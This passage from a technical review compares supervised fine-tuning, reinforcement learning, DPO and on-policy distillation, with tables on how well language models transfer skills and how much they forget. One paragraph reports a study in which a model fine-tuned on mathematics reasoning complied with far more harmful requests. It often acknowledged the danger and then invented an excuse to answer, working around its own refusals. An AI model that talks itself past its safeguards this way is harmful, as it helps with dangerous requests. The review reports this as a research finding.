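Varied prompts alone nearly solved renamed commands. They did almost nothing for the rule change that Chu and colleagues had tested, which made face cards worth 11, 12 and 13. That rule requires arithmetic with numbers above 10, which the model had not practised. When face cards counted as 5 instead, varied prompts raised success from 23% to 71%. So varied prompts taught the model to follow a new rule, but it needed chains of thought to learn to calculate with unfamiliar numbers.

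The comparison with RL is less reliable, partly because the RL models do not appear to have been trained with varied prompts. SFT on chains of thought without varied prompts scored worse than RL on symbols (22% against 55%), but better in the table's other five columns. Llama also learned Sokoban badly under RL, solving only 43% of familiar puzzles. Finally, for every method, Lin and colleagues reported the saved version of the model with the best average across the test conditions. This favours any method whose scores rise and then collapse, as plain SFT's did.

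### A dip and a recovery

Training time also matters. In *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) again trained Qwen3-14B-Base on chains of thought from Qwen3-32B, this time for 20,480 mathematics problems. After one pass through the data (one epoch), they saw much the same weak transfer as Huan and colleagues. Mathematics improved greatly, science and programming improved a little, and instruction following got worse. They then continued training for eight epochs.

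Although the model trained only on mathematics, its scores had risen by the end of training from 44.1% to 63.3% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and from 37.5% to 55.1% on LiveCodeBench, a programming test. The next table gives averages over three repetitions of the experiment. Its GPQA-Diamond score for the base model is the 41.8% reported in the paper's appendix.

| Epochs | LiveCodeBench | GPQA-Diamond | IFEval | Tokens per GPQA answer |
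|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 37.5 | 41.8 | 64.2 | 1,000 |
| ¼ | 15.5 | 29.3 | 35.6 | 23,300 |
| 1 | 42.0 | 46.1 | 58.2 | 17,000 |
| 4 | 53.3 | 60.0 | 65.9 | 10,000 |
| 8 | 54.5 | 63.4 | 68.4 | 9,000 |

The last column suggests that the model first learned to write at great length, as its teacher did, and only later learned to reach a conclusion. Early in training, its accuracy on GPQA-Diamond, which has four options per question, was close to chance. Its answers averaged 23,300 tokens against a limit of 32,768, so many of them probably reached the limit before finishing. In a geometry problem that the researchers examined, the model after half an epoch repeatedly noted that it was stuck but never changed its approach, and it used up its tokens without answering. The fully trained model made an arithmetic error on the same problem, but found and corrected it by checking the result with another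 method.

Repeating examples improved results, though one might expect it to encourage memorising. With the same number of training steps and the same batch size, eight passes over 2,500 examples gave 59.9% on GPQA-Diamond, while one pass over 20,000 gave 46.8%. Overfitting appeared only under harsher training, with 16 passes and a high learning rate that never decreased. Scores then fell on most tests, including mathematics.

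Some of the damage in earlier studies may also come from how they graded answers. HaluEval tests whether a model can tell if a text contains false information. The answers are yes or no, so guessing would score about 50%. Huan and colleagues' SFT model scored 2.3%, while Ren and colleagues' model, with the same base model and teacher, scored 76.0% after one epoch. Lost knowledge is a hard way to explain a score of 2.3%. More likely, the grading software could not find an answer in the expected form.

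Ren and colleagues also ran GRPO from the same base model on the same problems, with the same number of updates. SFT scored higher on all five reasoning tests, for instance 63.3% against 51.2% on GPQA-Diamond. They warn against reading this as a general ranking, because they did not match total compute. Their RL run was also weak, reaching 19.7% on the AIME 2024 competition, where Huan and colleagues' RL model, from the same base, reached 55.7%. Both teams compared a well-tuned version of one method with what may have been a poorly tuned version of the other.

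### Demonstrations that RL helped to write

SFT's best results above relied on training data produced with RL. In Lin and colleagues' experiment, the chains of thought came from a Qwen3-8B model that the researchers had first trained with RL on the same two games. They sampled 16 answers per problem and kept the correct ones. The experiment therefore compared RL with imitating a newer model that had already been through RL.

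A similar doubt applies to the experiment by Ren and colleagues, because its teacher models were also trained with RL. Ren and colleagues used Qwen3-32B and got similar results with DeepSeek-R1 as an alternative, which was also the teacher in Yue and colleagues' distillation comparison. QwQ-32B supplied chains of thought for a version of the experiment with programming problems. Habits such as checking a result or going back to an earlier step may have become common in these models because RL rewarded them. The experiment cannot separate RL's contribution from the effects of the teachers' pretraining and SFT.

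Demonstrations from an RL-trained model are not enough for good transfer, though, because Huan and colleagues' SFT model transferred poorly despite having the same teacher as Ren and colleagues'. Nor are they always necessary. In Sokoban, training on varied prompts fixed the problem of renamed commands, using plain answers written by a search program. For chains of thought, long and careful solutions written by people remain untested. The human-written solutions that Ren and colleagues tried were short and often skipped steps, so their poor results are weak evidence about how better ones would perform.

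*Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* comes closest to isolating the effect of where the SFT solutions come from. Its researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on mathematics, which raised its average on 12 tests of general reasoning from 33.8 to 43.8. They then applied SFT to the original Qwen2.5-7B, using correct solutions, one per problem, from either the RL-trained model or the larger Qwen3-14B. SFT on the RL-trained model's solutions transferred better than SFT on Qwen3-14B's, but not as well as RL itself.

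One solution per problem gives SFT much less data than RL, since GRPO sampled eight. When the researchers gave SFT as many correct solutions as RL had used, about 39,000, it came close to RL. When they added about 98,000 wrong solutions to match the total number RL had used, SFT matched RL. The researchers suggest that the wrong solutions helped because they often contain correct steps. Part of this result is expected, because SFT on enough samples from the RL-trained model should produce a near copy of it, including any abilities that transfer.

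However, a model trained on a mixture of 90% RL-trained model outputs and 10% Qwen3-14B outputs beat the RL-trained model, which pure copying should not allow. The researchers attribute this partly to the variety of solution methods in the data. They used a language model to label the methods and counted 138, most of them rare. Larger datasets covered more of the rare methods, and models trained on them used these methods more often in other subjects.

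Answer formatting may inflate the gains in this study as well. On MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning, the untrained Qwen2.5-7B scored 9.2%, about what guessing among ten options would give, and RL raised its score to 45.7%. But Ren and colleagues measured the same untrained model at 34.8%. Much of RL's apparent gain on this test could therefore have come from the model learning to present its answers in a form the scoring software could read.

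### The search for features that transfer

In *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) looked for the cause inside the network. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base and Qwen2.5-7B on Huan and colleagues' mathematics problems, using either SFT on Qwen3-32B's solutions or GRPO. They then compared the models' activations, the numbers each layer computes at each token.

They used a crosscoder, a small extra network that reconstructs this activity for several models at once from a shared set of features, only a few of which are active at a time. If a feature contributes with strength $w_0$ to the base model's activity and $w_1$ to the trained model's, the ratio

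$$\frac{w_1}{w_0 + w_1}$$

is 0.5 when both models use it equally and close to 1 when only the trained model uses it. SFT produced many features with a ratio near 1, mostly early in training. RL produced few, and the most distinctive ones kept changing until late in training.

To find the features behind transfer, Shi and colleagues took questions from five non-mathematical tests that the RL model got right and the base model got wrong. They kept the features that were clearly more active in the RL model on all five tests, which left 50 for the smaller model and 16 for the larger one. Setting these features to zero made the RL models get between 14% and 46% of the questions wrong. Forcing them to a high value in the base models, without any training, made those models answer between 12% and 56% correctly. On two further tests not used to choose the features, the losses were smaller and the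 gains were similar.

The choice of questions may make these effects look stronger than they are. The base model gets all of them wrong, so any disturbance that changes its answers can only raise its score. On PIQA, one of the two further tests, the gains were 28% and 33%, but each question has only two options, so every switch turns a wrong answer into a right one. Shi and colleagues do not report the effect of disturbing the same number of randomly chosen features, which would show how much of the gain is specific to the features they studied.

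The study also examined only the middle layer, and its SFT models had one epoch of training. Ren and colleagues' models had barely recovered from the dip at that point, so the many new features may be specific to that stage of training rather than typical of SFT in general.

Shi and colleagues conclude that the base model already had the knowledge and that RL made it more likely to use it. Their scores fit this, since RL on mathematics helped with everyday knowledge only where the base model had scored poorly. On CommonsenseQA, which has five options per question, Qwen3-4B-Base scored 20.1%, no better than guessing, and RL raised its score to 50.5%. Qwen2.5-7B already scored 77.6%, and after RL it scored 76.1%.

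### When each method transfers

RL transfers only from a suitable starting point. When Chu and colleagues skipped the initial SFT, every RL run on the card game failed, because the base model wrote long, rambling answers from which the checker could not extract an equation. DeepSeek's work on R1 suggests that stronger base models may not need this step. RL also failed after too much SFT. It could not restore the lost ability of a navigation model that chose under 1% of steps correctly after the rule change. This makes sense, because RL also trained only on compass directions, where a model that ignores the instructions still earns full reward. RL seems to have preserved the model's existing ability to read instructions, but it could not reward the model for regaining that ability once lost.

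For SFT, whatever may change later has to vary in the training data, and the demonstrations have to be good. Ren and colleagues compared four datasets of about 20,000 examples each, with eight epochs of training on Qwen3-14B-Base:

| Demonstrations | AIME 2024 | LiveCodeBench | GPQA-Diamond | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 14.7 | 37.5 | 44.1 | 64.2 |
| Mathematics, full chains of thought | 66.0 | 55.1 | 63.3 | 68.9 |
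| The same, final explanation only | 17.0 | 40.3 | 48.3 | 71.7 |
| Mathematics, human solutions of mixed quality | 14.0 | 20.4 | 38.4 | 52.8 |
| Arithmetic game, full chains of thought | 41.7 | 43.8 | 53.0 | 61.3 |

Training on the human solutions nearly halved the programming score and did not help with mathematics. Countdown, the arithmetic game in the last row, is similar to the one Chu and colleagues used to show that SFT memorises. SFT on Countdown with chains of thought to imitate almost tripled the score on competition mathematics and improved science and programming, though it slightly reduced instruction following.

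The student model also has to be capable enough. A 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model trained on the same full mathematics solutions fell from 14.3% to 9.4% on GPQA-Diamond and from 58.9% to 56.2% on a standard mathematics test, though it gained on MMLU-Pro. Its answers stayed very long. On one problem, it found the right candidates early, then wrote dozens of times that it should check them until it ran out of tokens.

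Unwanted behaviour can transfer as well. Ren and colleagues tested a 14-billion-parameter model on 300 harmful requests. It fully complied with 20.0% of them before SFT on mathematics and 53.7% after SFT with full chains of thought, but only 23.3% when the demonstrations contained just the final explanations. The model trained on full chains of thought often began by noting the danger, then found an excuse to answer, such as an educational purpose. Ren and colleagues suspect that it had learned to keep looking for ways around obstacles, including its own refusals.

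## Which part of reinforcement learning produces the gain?

When a model trained with RL beats one trained with SFT, the reward is only one possible cause. The RL model was also trained on its own texts, and its training made bad texts less likely as well as good ones more likely. Researchers have tried to vary these factors one at a time. Experiments on how well a model learns a new task point to different factors than experiments on how much it forgets of its old ones.

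### Why a reward model shouldn't help

In RL from human feedback, a reward model learns from people's comparisons of texts and then scores new texts from the language model. Swamy and colleagues point out that this extra step can't add information about people's preferences, because the reward model learns them only from the comparisons and no person judges the new texts. Yet RL from human feedback usually beats methods that train the language model directly on the comparisons.

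The best-known direct method is direct preference optimisation (DPO). For a prompt with a preferred text $y_w$ and a rejected text $y_l$, it minimises

$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_0(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_0(y_l \mid x)}\right)$$

This is the reward-model loss, except that a text's score is now $\beta$ times the logarithm of how many times more likely the text has become since training began. DPO is offline because it trains on a fixed set of pairs and never samples from the model.

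Swamy and colleagues prove that under idealised conditions DPO and RL end with the same model. The critical condition is that reward models and policies can express the same functions, so that every possible reward model equals $\beta \log(\pi/\pi_0)$ for some policy $\pi$. In simplified form, the proof has two steps. Fitting the reward model and running DPO minimise the same loss over the same functions, so they find the same minimum. If DPO arrives at the policy $\hat\pi$, the reward model must be $\hat r = \beta \log(\hat\pi/\pi_0)$. RL then maximises this reward minus the usual KL penalty:

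$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\beta \log \frac{\hat\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}\right] - \beta\, \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}\right] = -\beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \hat\pi)$$

The starting model cancels out. The right-hand side is highest when the divergence is zero, at $\pi = \hat\pi$, so RL arrives at the policy DPO had already produced.

For example, suppose a model gives summaries A and B equal probability, 80% of people prefer B, and $\beta$ is 1. The best-fitting reward for B is 1.39 higher than for A, and RL on that reward multiplies B's odds by $e^{1.39} = 4$. DPO raises the same odds until they match people's 4-to-1 preference for B, so both methods give B a probability of 80%.

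They also prove a link between SFT and SPIN, a method that treats each reference text as preferred and a text from the model as rejected. With a linear loss, SPIN's average update is exactly the SFT update. Lowering the probability of all the model's samples equally has no effect on average, for the same reason that REINFORCE can subtract a baseline. A model therefore learns nothing on average from its own texts unless something separates the good ones from the bad ones.

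RL's advantage over supervised fine-tuning is puzzling only when the reward comes from a fixed dataset. Running tests on newly written code produces information that no dataset contained, and so does having a person judge new summaries. With such rewards, RL may do better simply because it has more information to learn from.

### The same comparisons, with and without sampling

Swamy and colleagues tested the theory on Stiennon and colleagues' Reddit comparisons, using Pythia models with 1.4 to 6.9 billion parameters. They started both the offline and on-policy versions from an SFT model and trained both with DPO, so a difference between DPO and PPO could not affect the result. The offline version trained on the human comparisons. For the on-policy version, they fitted a reward model to those comparisons, starting from the same SFT model. The summariser then wrote 25 summaries of each post,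 the reward model ranked them, and the highest and lowest became a new pair for DPO.

On-policy DPO had a higher win rate than offline DPO after the same number of training steps. Its lead stayed at roughly 10 to 12 percentage points as the researchers trained on smaller and smaller fractions of the comparisons. GPT-4o judged the summaries, but its preferences as a judge can't fully explain the lead, because a round of on-policy training also improved the mathematical objective that both methods share. That round started from the finished offline model and used no new human data.

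The comparison is narrower than one between RL and SFT, because both versions learned from judgements about pairs and neither was limited to imitating references. The on-policy version also needed extra computation to write and rank the summaries. It generated them all before the round of training began, so by the end of the round they came from a slightly outdated model.

### Explanations that fell short

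Both versions in this experiment used the same form of regularisation, which counts against the proposal that offline methods do worse because they fail to keep the model close to its starting point. Swamy and colleagues also cite earlier work in which adding an explicit KL penalty to DPO narrowed the gap without closing it.

Another possibility is that extra samples make the optimisation easier even when they contain no new information. To test this, the researchers had the model write summaries for additional posts, which nearly tripled the training data but hardly raised the win rate.

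Reward models might also benefit more than policies from varied data, and the human comparisons covered summaries from many different systems. Swamy and colleagues therefore built a narrower dataset from pairs of summaries that the SFT model had written, with GPT-4o choosing the winners. An on-policy round that started from the offline DPO model still improved the summaries, but one that started from the SFT model now only matched offline DPO. They expected the second result, since that round amounted to relabelling the same kind of summaries with a learned judge. Offline DPO caught up once its pairs came from the model too, which suggests that part of the original lead came from training on the model's own texts.

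The researchers then compared three kinds of reward model trained on the same comparisons. An ordinary one gives the whole text a single score. Another adds up token log-probabilities, as a policy does, and the third measures those log-probabilities against the starting model, as DPO does. The ordinary reward model was the most accurate on held-out comparisons, and the DPO version was the least. They ranked in the same order when each chose the best of many summaries. A single score is evidently easier to learn than a full set of next-token probabilities, but this finding doesn't explain why.

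### Is judging easier than writing?

Swamy and colleagues favour the explanation that judging summaries well takes a simpler function than writing them well. They compare this to a maze, where judging a route only requires checking that it reaches the exit without crossing a wall, while a policy has to give the right direction at every point.

Neural networks tend to learn simple functions from fewer examples, even when they could express complicated ones. Fitting a reward model therefore tends to produce a simple reward function, and RL then finds the policy that scores highest under it. DPO has to search all policies, including many that would not score highest under any simple reward function. Swamy and colleagues argue that RL's smaller search needs less data. The equivalence proof does not account for this because it covers only which functions the networks can express, not how many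 examples they need to learn them.

In support, they found that using a reward model much smaller than the summariser to select among its summaries worked almost as well as using one of the same size. Larger ones brought no discernible improvement. If judging summaries were as complicated as writing them, we would expect the smaller reward models to do worse.

However, reward model size is only an indirect measure of task difficulty. The smallest reward models in the study had 1.4 billion parameters and had been through pretraining and SFT. If the comparisons were too few or too noisy, extra parameters would not have helped even on a hard task. Choosing the best of several summaries also tests a reward model less severely than RL does, because RL moves further from the texts the reward model was trained on. Stiennon and colleagues' smaller reward model was the one that overrated pleas for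 advice, and Gao and colleagues found that larger reward models held up better under heavy optimisation.

If the hypothesis is right, on-policy training should also lose its advantage when judging is no easier than writing. Swamy and colleagues tested this in two ways. They cut the summaries to two words, so that writing required almost no planning, and the on-policy gain shrank to about one percentage point. They also replaced human preferences with ROUGE-L. To judge summaries by ROUGE-L, a model would have to know the words of every reference summary, and a model that knew them could write them itself. On-policy training brought no gain in this test, but a second pass of offline DPO raised the score slightly, so the model could still improve.

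Both results match the prediction, but they have other possible explanations. The researchers sampled at a temperature of 0.1, which makes outputs very similar, so the 25 two-word summaries of one post may have differed too little to form a useful pair. In the ROUGE-L test, the reward model had to predict the overlap without access to the reference, so its scores may have been inaccurate. The result doesn't conflict with the gains Paulus and colleagues got from RL on ROUGE-L, because they computed the true score from the reference for every new summary. Swamy and colleagues claim only that this hypothesis has the least evidence against it, and they don't rule out contributions from the other explanations.

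### Fine-tuning on correct answers is also RL

Swamy and colleagues compared two ways of learning from judgements. A separate line of work keeps the reward as simple as possible and asks what on-policy data contribute. Suppose a checker gives each answer a reward of 1 or 0, and the model answers a prompt correctly with probability $p$. Without a baseline, wrong answers drop out of the REINFORCE gradient:

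$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[r(y)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y)\big] = p\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y) \,\big|\, y \text{ correct}\big]$$

The expectation on the right is the direction of an SFT step on the model's own correct answers, so rejection sampling is a policy gradient method.

In the earlier example, the model writes summaries A, B and C with probabilities of 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05. If a checker accepts B and C, RL changes their logits by −0.21, +0.175 and +0.035 on average. The accepted summaries are 83% B and 17% C, and SFT on that mixture changes the logits by −0.70, +0.583 and +0.117. Multiplying these changes by the success rate, 0.30, gives the RL figures.

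In practice, how closely rejection sampling follows RL depends on how many correct answers the developer keeps per prompt and whether they come from the current model. Keeping every correct answer gives easy prompts more weight, exactly as the factor $p$ does. Keeping one per prompt removes that factor, and training then raises the average logarithm of the success rate, which puts more emphasis on hard prompts. The equation holds only for answers from the current model, but rejection sampling often draws one batch from the starting model and trains on it for many steps.

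### Why RL forgets less

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, used this link to study catastrophic forgetting, the loss of earlier abilities when a model trains on something new. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics, chemistry questions or the use of software tools, and a robot-control model on picking up a can. For the language models, they measured forgetting on six unrelated benchmarks. They tried dozens of settings for SFT and for GRPO without a KL penalty, then compared the best trade-offs each method reached between learning the new task and keeping earlier abilities, so a poor choice of settings is unlikely to explain the result.

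Scores on the old benchmarks stayed almost unchanged as RL improved performance on the new task, but they fell with SFT. The drop was sharpest after training on mathematics, where even small gains on the new task came with large losses on the old benchmarks.

To find the cause, Shenfeld and colleagues built a toy version that they could train until it stopped improving, under many different conditions. Doing this with large language models would take too much compute. A small network learned to recognise handwritten digits and pictures of clothes. It was then trained only to decide whether a digit was even or odd, and the researchers measured how well it still recognised clothes. Any even digit counted as correct for an image of an even digit. SFT trained the network on one arbitrary set of correct labels, while RL rewarded any correct answer.

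The KL divergence from the starting model to the trained one, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_0 \,\|\, \pi)$, measured on the new task, accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting ($R^2 = 0.96$), and a single curve fitted both SFT and RL. Measures of how much the network's parameters had changed accounted for at most 58%. In the language models, KL divergence accounted for 71%.

If divergence from the starting model determines forgetting, SFT should also cause little forgetting when its labels stay close to the model's existing outputs. Suppose the starting network sees a 4 and gives probabilities of 0.5 to "4", 0.1 to "8" and 0.4 to "9", where both "4" and "8" count as correct. The closest distribution that is always correct removes the "9" and scales up the others, to 0.83 and 0.17. Shenfeld and colleagues computed such ideal labels for the toy task, and SFT on them caused less forgetting than RL.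 SFT on the outputs of a network trained with RL matched RL. In this task, at least, the choice of training labels explained RL's advantage.

On-policy training tends towards nearby solutions because it starts from what the model already writes. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that discarding a model's wrong answers gives the always-correct distribution with the smallest $\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0)$. If summaries B and C are correct and have a combined probability of 0.30, discarding A and keeping B and C in their original proportions gives a divergence of $\log(1/0.30)$, or 1.2. A dataset containing only C would give 3.0. They also prove that policy gradient training ends at the nearest perfect policy, though only when the set of policies is convex. The proofs use the opposite direction of KL from the one that best predicted forgetting, but in the toy task the direction used in the proofs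 predicted it almost as well, with an $R^2$ of 0.93.

They then separated on-policy data from learning from wrong answers, using four methods on the chemistry questions:

| Who wrote the answers? | Correct answers only | Correct and wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| The model being trained | REINFORCE with a 0/1 reward | GRPO |
| Another source | SFT | SimPO |

REINFORCE with a 0/1 reward caused about as little forgetting as GRPO. SimPO, which resembles DPO but doesn't compare the model with its starting point, caused about as much as SFT. Training on the model's own answers protected its old abilities, and learning from mistakes made little difference.

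### What on-policy data leave unexplained

In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) reached the same conclusion with models from two families. They ran SFT on correct answers from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. The table shows each method's gain on the task it trained on and its average loss on other tasks, both in percentage points. A negative loss is an improvement.

| Model and training task | SFT gain | SFT loss | REINFORCE gain | REINFORCE loss | GRPO gain | GRPO loss |
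|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, instructions | 25.2 | 27.8 | 17.8 | 7.7 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| Llama 8B, general knowledge | 11.1 | 38.5 | 8.6 | −0.1 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| Llama 8B, arithmetic game | 25.5 | 36.4 | 7.5 | −0.8 | 60.4 | −0.5 |
| Qwen 7B, instructions | 24.2 | 5.6 | 5.7 | 2.9 | 17.0 | 0.2 |
| Qwen 7B, general knowledge | 9.4 | 14.6 | 6.4 | −0.6 | 8.4 | 0.2 |
| Qwen 7B, arithmetic game | 10.4 | 29.2 | 11.9 | −0.1 | 29.2 | −0.3 |

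REINFORCE and GRPO both train a model on its own answers, and both caused little forgetting. But models learned far more with GRPO, especially on the arithmetic game. Training on the model's own answers therefore seems to explain why RL preserves old abilities, while GRPO's comparison of answers helps the model learn the new task. Removing GRPO's KL penalty made little difference, except when the Llama models were trained on instructions.

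Some of the drops in performance after SFT look more like a change in behaviour than lost knowledge. After SFT on the arithmetic game, the Llama model's win rate in open-ended conversation fell from 41.6% to 0.0%. It seems more likely that the model was answering everything as if it were part of the game than that it had entirely forgotten how to converse. The same ambiguity affected the tests of transfer.

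Chen and colleagues also fine-tuned models on correct answers sampled from the starting model, up to five per prompt. Shenfeld and colleagues proved that a model that learned this distribution perfectly would be the closest to the starting model of all those that always answer correctly. In practice, models trained this way forgot a lot. A 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on general knowledge lost 14.0 points on other tasks, compared with 0.5 for GRPO. This is probably because five samples represent the distribution poorly, so the model learns their exact wording. With fresh samples and a 0/1 reward, the average update falls to zero once every answer is correct, whereas the SFT loss on a fixed dataset keeps pulling the model towards the same texts.

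Refreshing the data only at the start of each pass removed most of the forgetting. The models matched or exceeded ordinary SFT on the new task and lost little or nothing on other tasks. So developers may be able to keep much of RL's protection against forgetting without sampling at every step.

KL divergence predicted forgetting less well here than in Shenfeld and colleagues' experiments. Its correlation with the losses was 0.52, a linear $R^2$ of about 0.27. The 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model had a KL divergence of only 3.0 from its starting point when it lost those 14.0 points, but after GRPO on the arithmetic game it had a divergence of 34.9 and lost 0.9 points. Differences between tasks, such as answer length, may make the raw figures hard to compare. But even on the same task, SFT on the larger Llama model's answers produced three times as much divergence in the Qwen model as SFT on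 its own answers, and the model forgot slightly less.

RL's resistance to forgetting is surprising because, on the textbook reading of KL divergence, SFT (forward KL) should preserve old behaviour better than RL (reverse KL). Chen and colleagues simulated this with bell curves. When the model was a single curve that had to move from an old task to a new one, forward KL caused slightly less forgetting. When the model had a separate curve for each task, reverse KL moved only the new-task curve, while forward KL also took probability away from the old-task curve. A pretrained language model probably resembles the second case, because it can already do many different things. However, reverse KL also caused forgetting when the new task was far from anything the simulated model could do.

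### Lai and colleagues' explanation

Lai, Zhao and colleagues (2025) also found, in *Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Naturally Mitigates Forgetting in Continual Post-Training*, that RL causes less forgetting, but they explained it differently. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on seven sets of questions about images, one after another. By the end, accuracy on the first set, which covered science, had fallen from 95.2% to 76.1% with SFT and from a peak of 95.6% to 93.0% with GRPO. On MMLU-Pro, SFT lowered the score from 47.5% to 30.6%, while GRPO raised it slightly. Neither the KL penalty nor writing out a chain of thought was the main reason RL reduced forgetting, although training without the penalty became unstable.

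Lai and colleagues' argument is about which problems change the model. SFT trains on every reference, including answers far beyond the model's ability. RL learns mainly from problems the model can sometimes solve, so it makes fewer disruptive changes. Shenfeld and colleagues describe this explanation differently, as giving the credit to wrong answers.

An earlier version of the paper supported this with a theorem. Under the theorem, the average disturbance that an RL update causes to parameters that matter for earlier tasks equals the SFT disturbance multiplied by the variance of the reward, plus an error term. For a 0/1 reward, the variance is $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the model's success rate. This is 0.25 when the model succeeds half the time and about 0.01 when it succeeds 1% of the time. But GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, which cancels this scaling in any group with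 both right and wrong answers. The theorem therefore doesn't explain the results of GRPO, the best-performing algorithm in the study. The June 2026 version relies on measurements of how the model learns from problems of different difficulty.

Lai and colleagues also removed the problems that the model failed in every trial attempt, which left about half the data. By their explanation, this should have done little harm, but forgetting rose from 2.3 to 4.5 points and average accuracy fell from 60.0% to 57.5%. This may be because some of the removed problems would have become solvable later in training.

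Shenfeld and colleagues' four-way comparison can't rule out this explanation, because REINFORCE with a 0/1 reward also learns nothing from problems the model never solves. Chen and colleagues' experiment is a better test. They fine-tuned models on correct answers from the starting model, which also limited training to problems it could solve, and those models still forgot a great deal. Choosing solvable problems without fresh samples is therefore not enough to prevent forgetting, though it may help.

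The size of RL's advantage in Lai and colleagues' study is also uncertain. The SFT runs used a learning rate ten times as high as the RL runs. RL also learned some of the tasks less well, ending with 41.3% on a set of medical images, compared with 62.2% for SFT. A model that changes less on a new task has less opportunity to damage its performance on old ones. *Why Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Enables MLLMs Preserve Prior Knowledge Better* describes the same trade-off for jigsaw puzzles, chosen because they were absent from public pretraining data. Models trained with RL learned the puzzles more slowly than those trained with SFT, but retained prior knowledge that the SFT models lost.

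RL can also cause forgetting. In *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained models on a newer and more varied series of visual reasoning tasks, and the models trained with standard RL severely forgot earlier tasks. They attribute this to how developers apply the KL penalty, which limits changes in the model's behaviour on prompts from the current task rather than on earlier tasks, where forgetting occurs. A penalty designed to approximate the change on earlier tasks, without storing their data, consistently reduced forgetting.

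### On-policy data with a teacher instead of a reward

If the model's own texts provide much of the benefit, a task reward may not be necessary. On-policy distillation replaces it with a stronger teacher's signal at each token the student writes. In *SimOPD* (2026), this signal is a reward that compares the two models' probabilities for the token:

$$r_t = \log \frac{\pi_T(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

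where $\pi_T$ is the teacher and $\pi_\theta$ the student. In the earlier case of a summary with one wrong date, the student might have given the date a probability of 0.5 and the teacher 0.01. The date's reward is then −3.9, while tokens that both models find equally likely get a reward of zero. By contrast, as *Inductive Feedback for Mixed-Policy Distillation* (2026) notes, GRPO gives every token in a text the same advantage.

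These rewards, summed over a text and averaged over the student's samples, equal $-\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_T)$. This is the objective from the equivalence proof, with the teacher in place of the DPO policy. The student maximizes it by matching the teacher exactly, so the objective doesn't reward surpassing the teacher. On-policy distillation is still imitation, but like DAgger, it corrects the student on prefixes the student writes itself.

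*Extremely Sparse Supervision Incentivizes Reasoning Ability* (2026) describes ordinary SFT on a teacher's texts as the offline counterpart to on-policy distillation, using only the tokens the teacher sampled. On-policy distillation usually scores only sampled tokens too, according to *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (2026). Comparing the teacher's and student's probabilities for the whole vocabulary gives a fuller signal but takes much more memory.

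The dense feedback can save a great deal of computation. Maginative's *Thinking Machines Claims 30x Cost Cut for Training AI Models* reports that on-policy distillation at Thinking Machines, an AI company, matched RL with about a tenth of the computation. This saving depends on already having a capable teacher, which may itself have been trained with RL. LMSYS's *OPD Support in Miles* (2026) describes a test without any task reward, in which a Qwen3.5 model learned to reason more briefly from a teacher and kept its own performance. The blog post *On Policy Distillation* (2026) calls the method's usual per-token estimate surprisingly brittle on long tasks.

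A model can also be its own teacher if it is given extra information in that role. In *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026) put an expert's demonstration in the teacher's prompt but not in the student's. The student writes its own answer, and the teacher, a copy of the same model, corrects it token by token. Models trained this way learned new tasks more accurately than with SFT and forgot substantially less. All the information came from demonstrations, as in SFT, so the improvement required neither a task reward nor a stronger model.

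*Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026) gives the teacher feedback from the environment, such as error messages, instead of a demonstration. In its experiments, training on texts that the teacher wrote worked substantially worse than training on the student's own texts. This is unusually direct evidence for the benefit of on-policy data, because in both cases the teacher was a better-informed version of the student rather than a different, more capable model.

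### Reweighting the SFT loss

Another approach keeps the reference texts and changes only how much each one counts in training. Jiang and colleagues showed that SFT is equivalent to RL in which the reference earns a reward of one divided by the model's current probability for it. Multiplying the SFT loss by that probability, treated as a constant, cancels the division. Dynamic fine-tuning, a 2025 method, applies this weight to each token.

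In the three-summary example, ordinary SFT raises the reference's logit by $1-p$, and the reweighted loss raises it by $p(1-p)$. Reweighting therefore reduces the increase from 0.30 to 0.21 if the reference is A, and from 0.95 to 0.0475 if it is C, which the model writes only 5% of the time. The reduced increases equal what RL would produce on average if it gave a reward of 1 for the reference and 0 for everything else.

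Weighting each token separately matters for long texts. The probability of a whole reference is usually so close to zero that weighting by it would make the update vanish, as happened when Kwiatkowski and colleagues rewarded the plain probability of long answers. Single tokens seldom have that problem. But the reweighted loss still trains the model on prefixes it didn't write, and it can't favor a better text over the reference. It should disturb the model less than SFT because it gives less weight to the tokens the model rates least likely. When those tokens are names or facts the model hasn't learned, they are also the ones where training is most needed.
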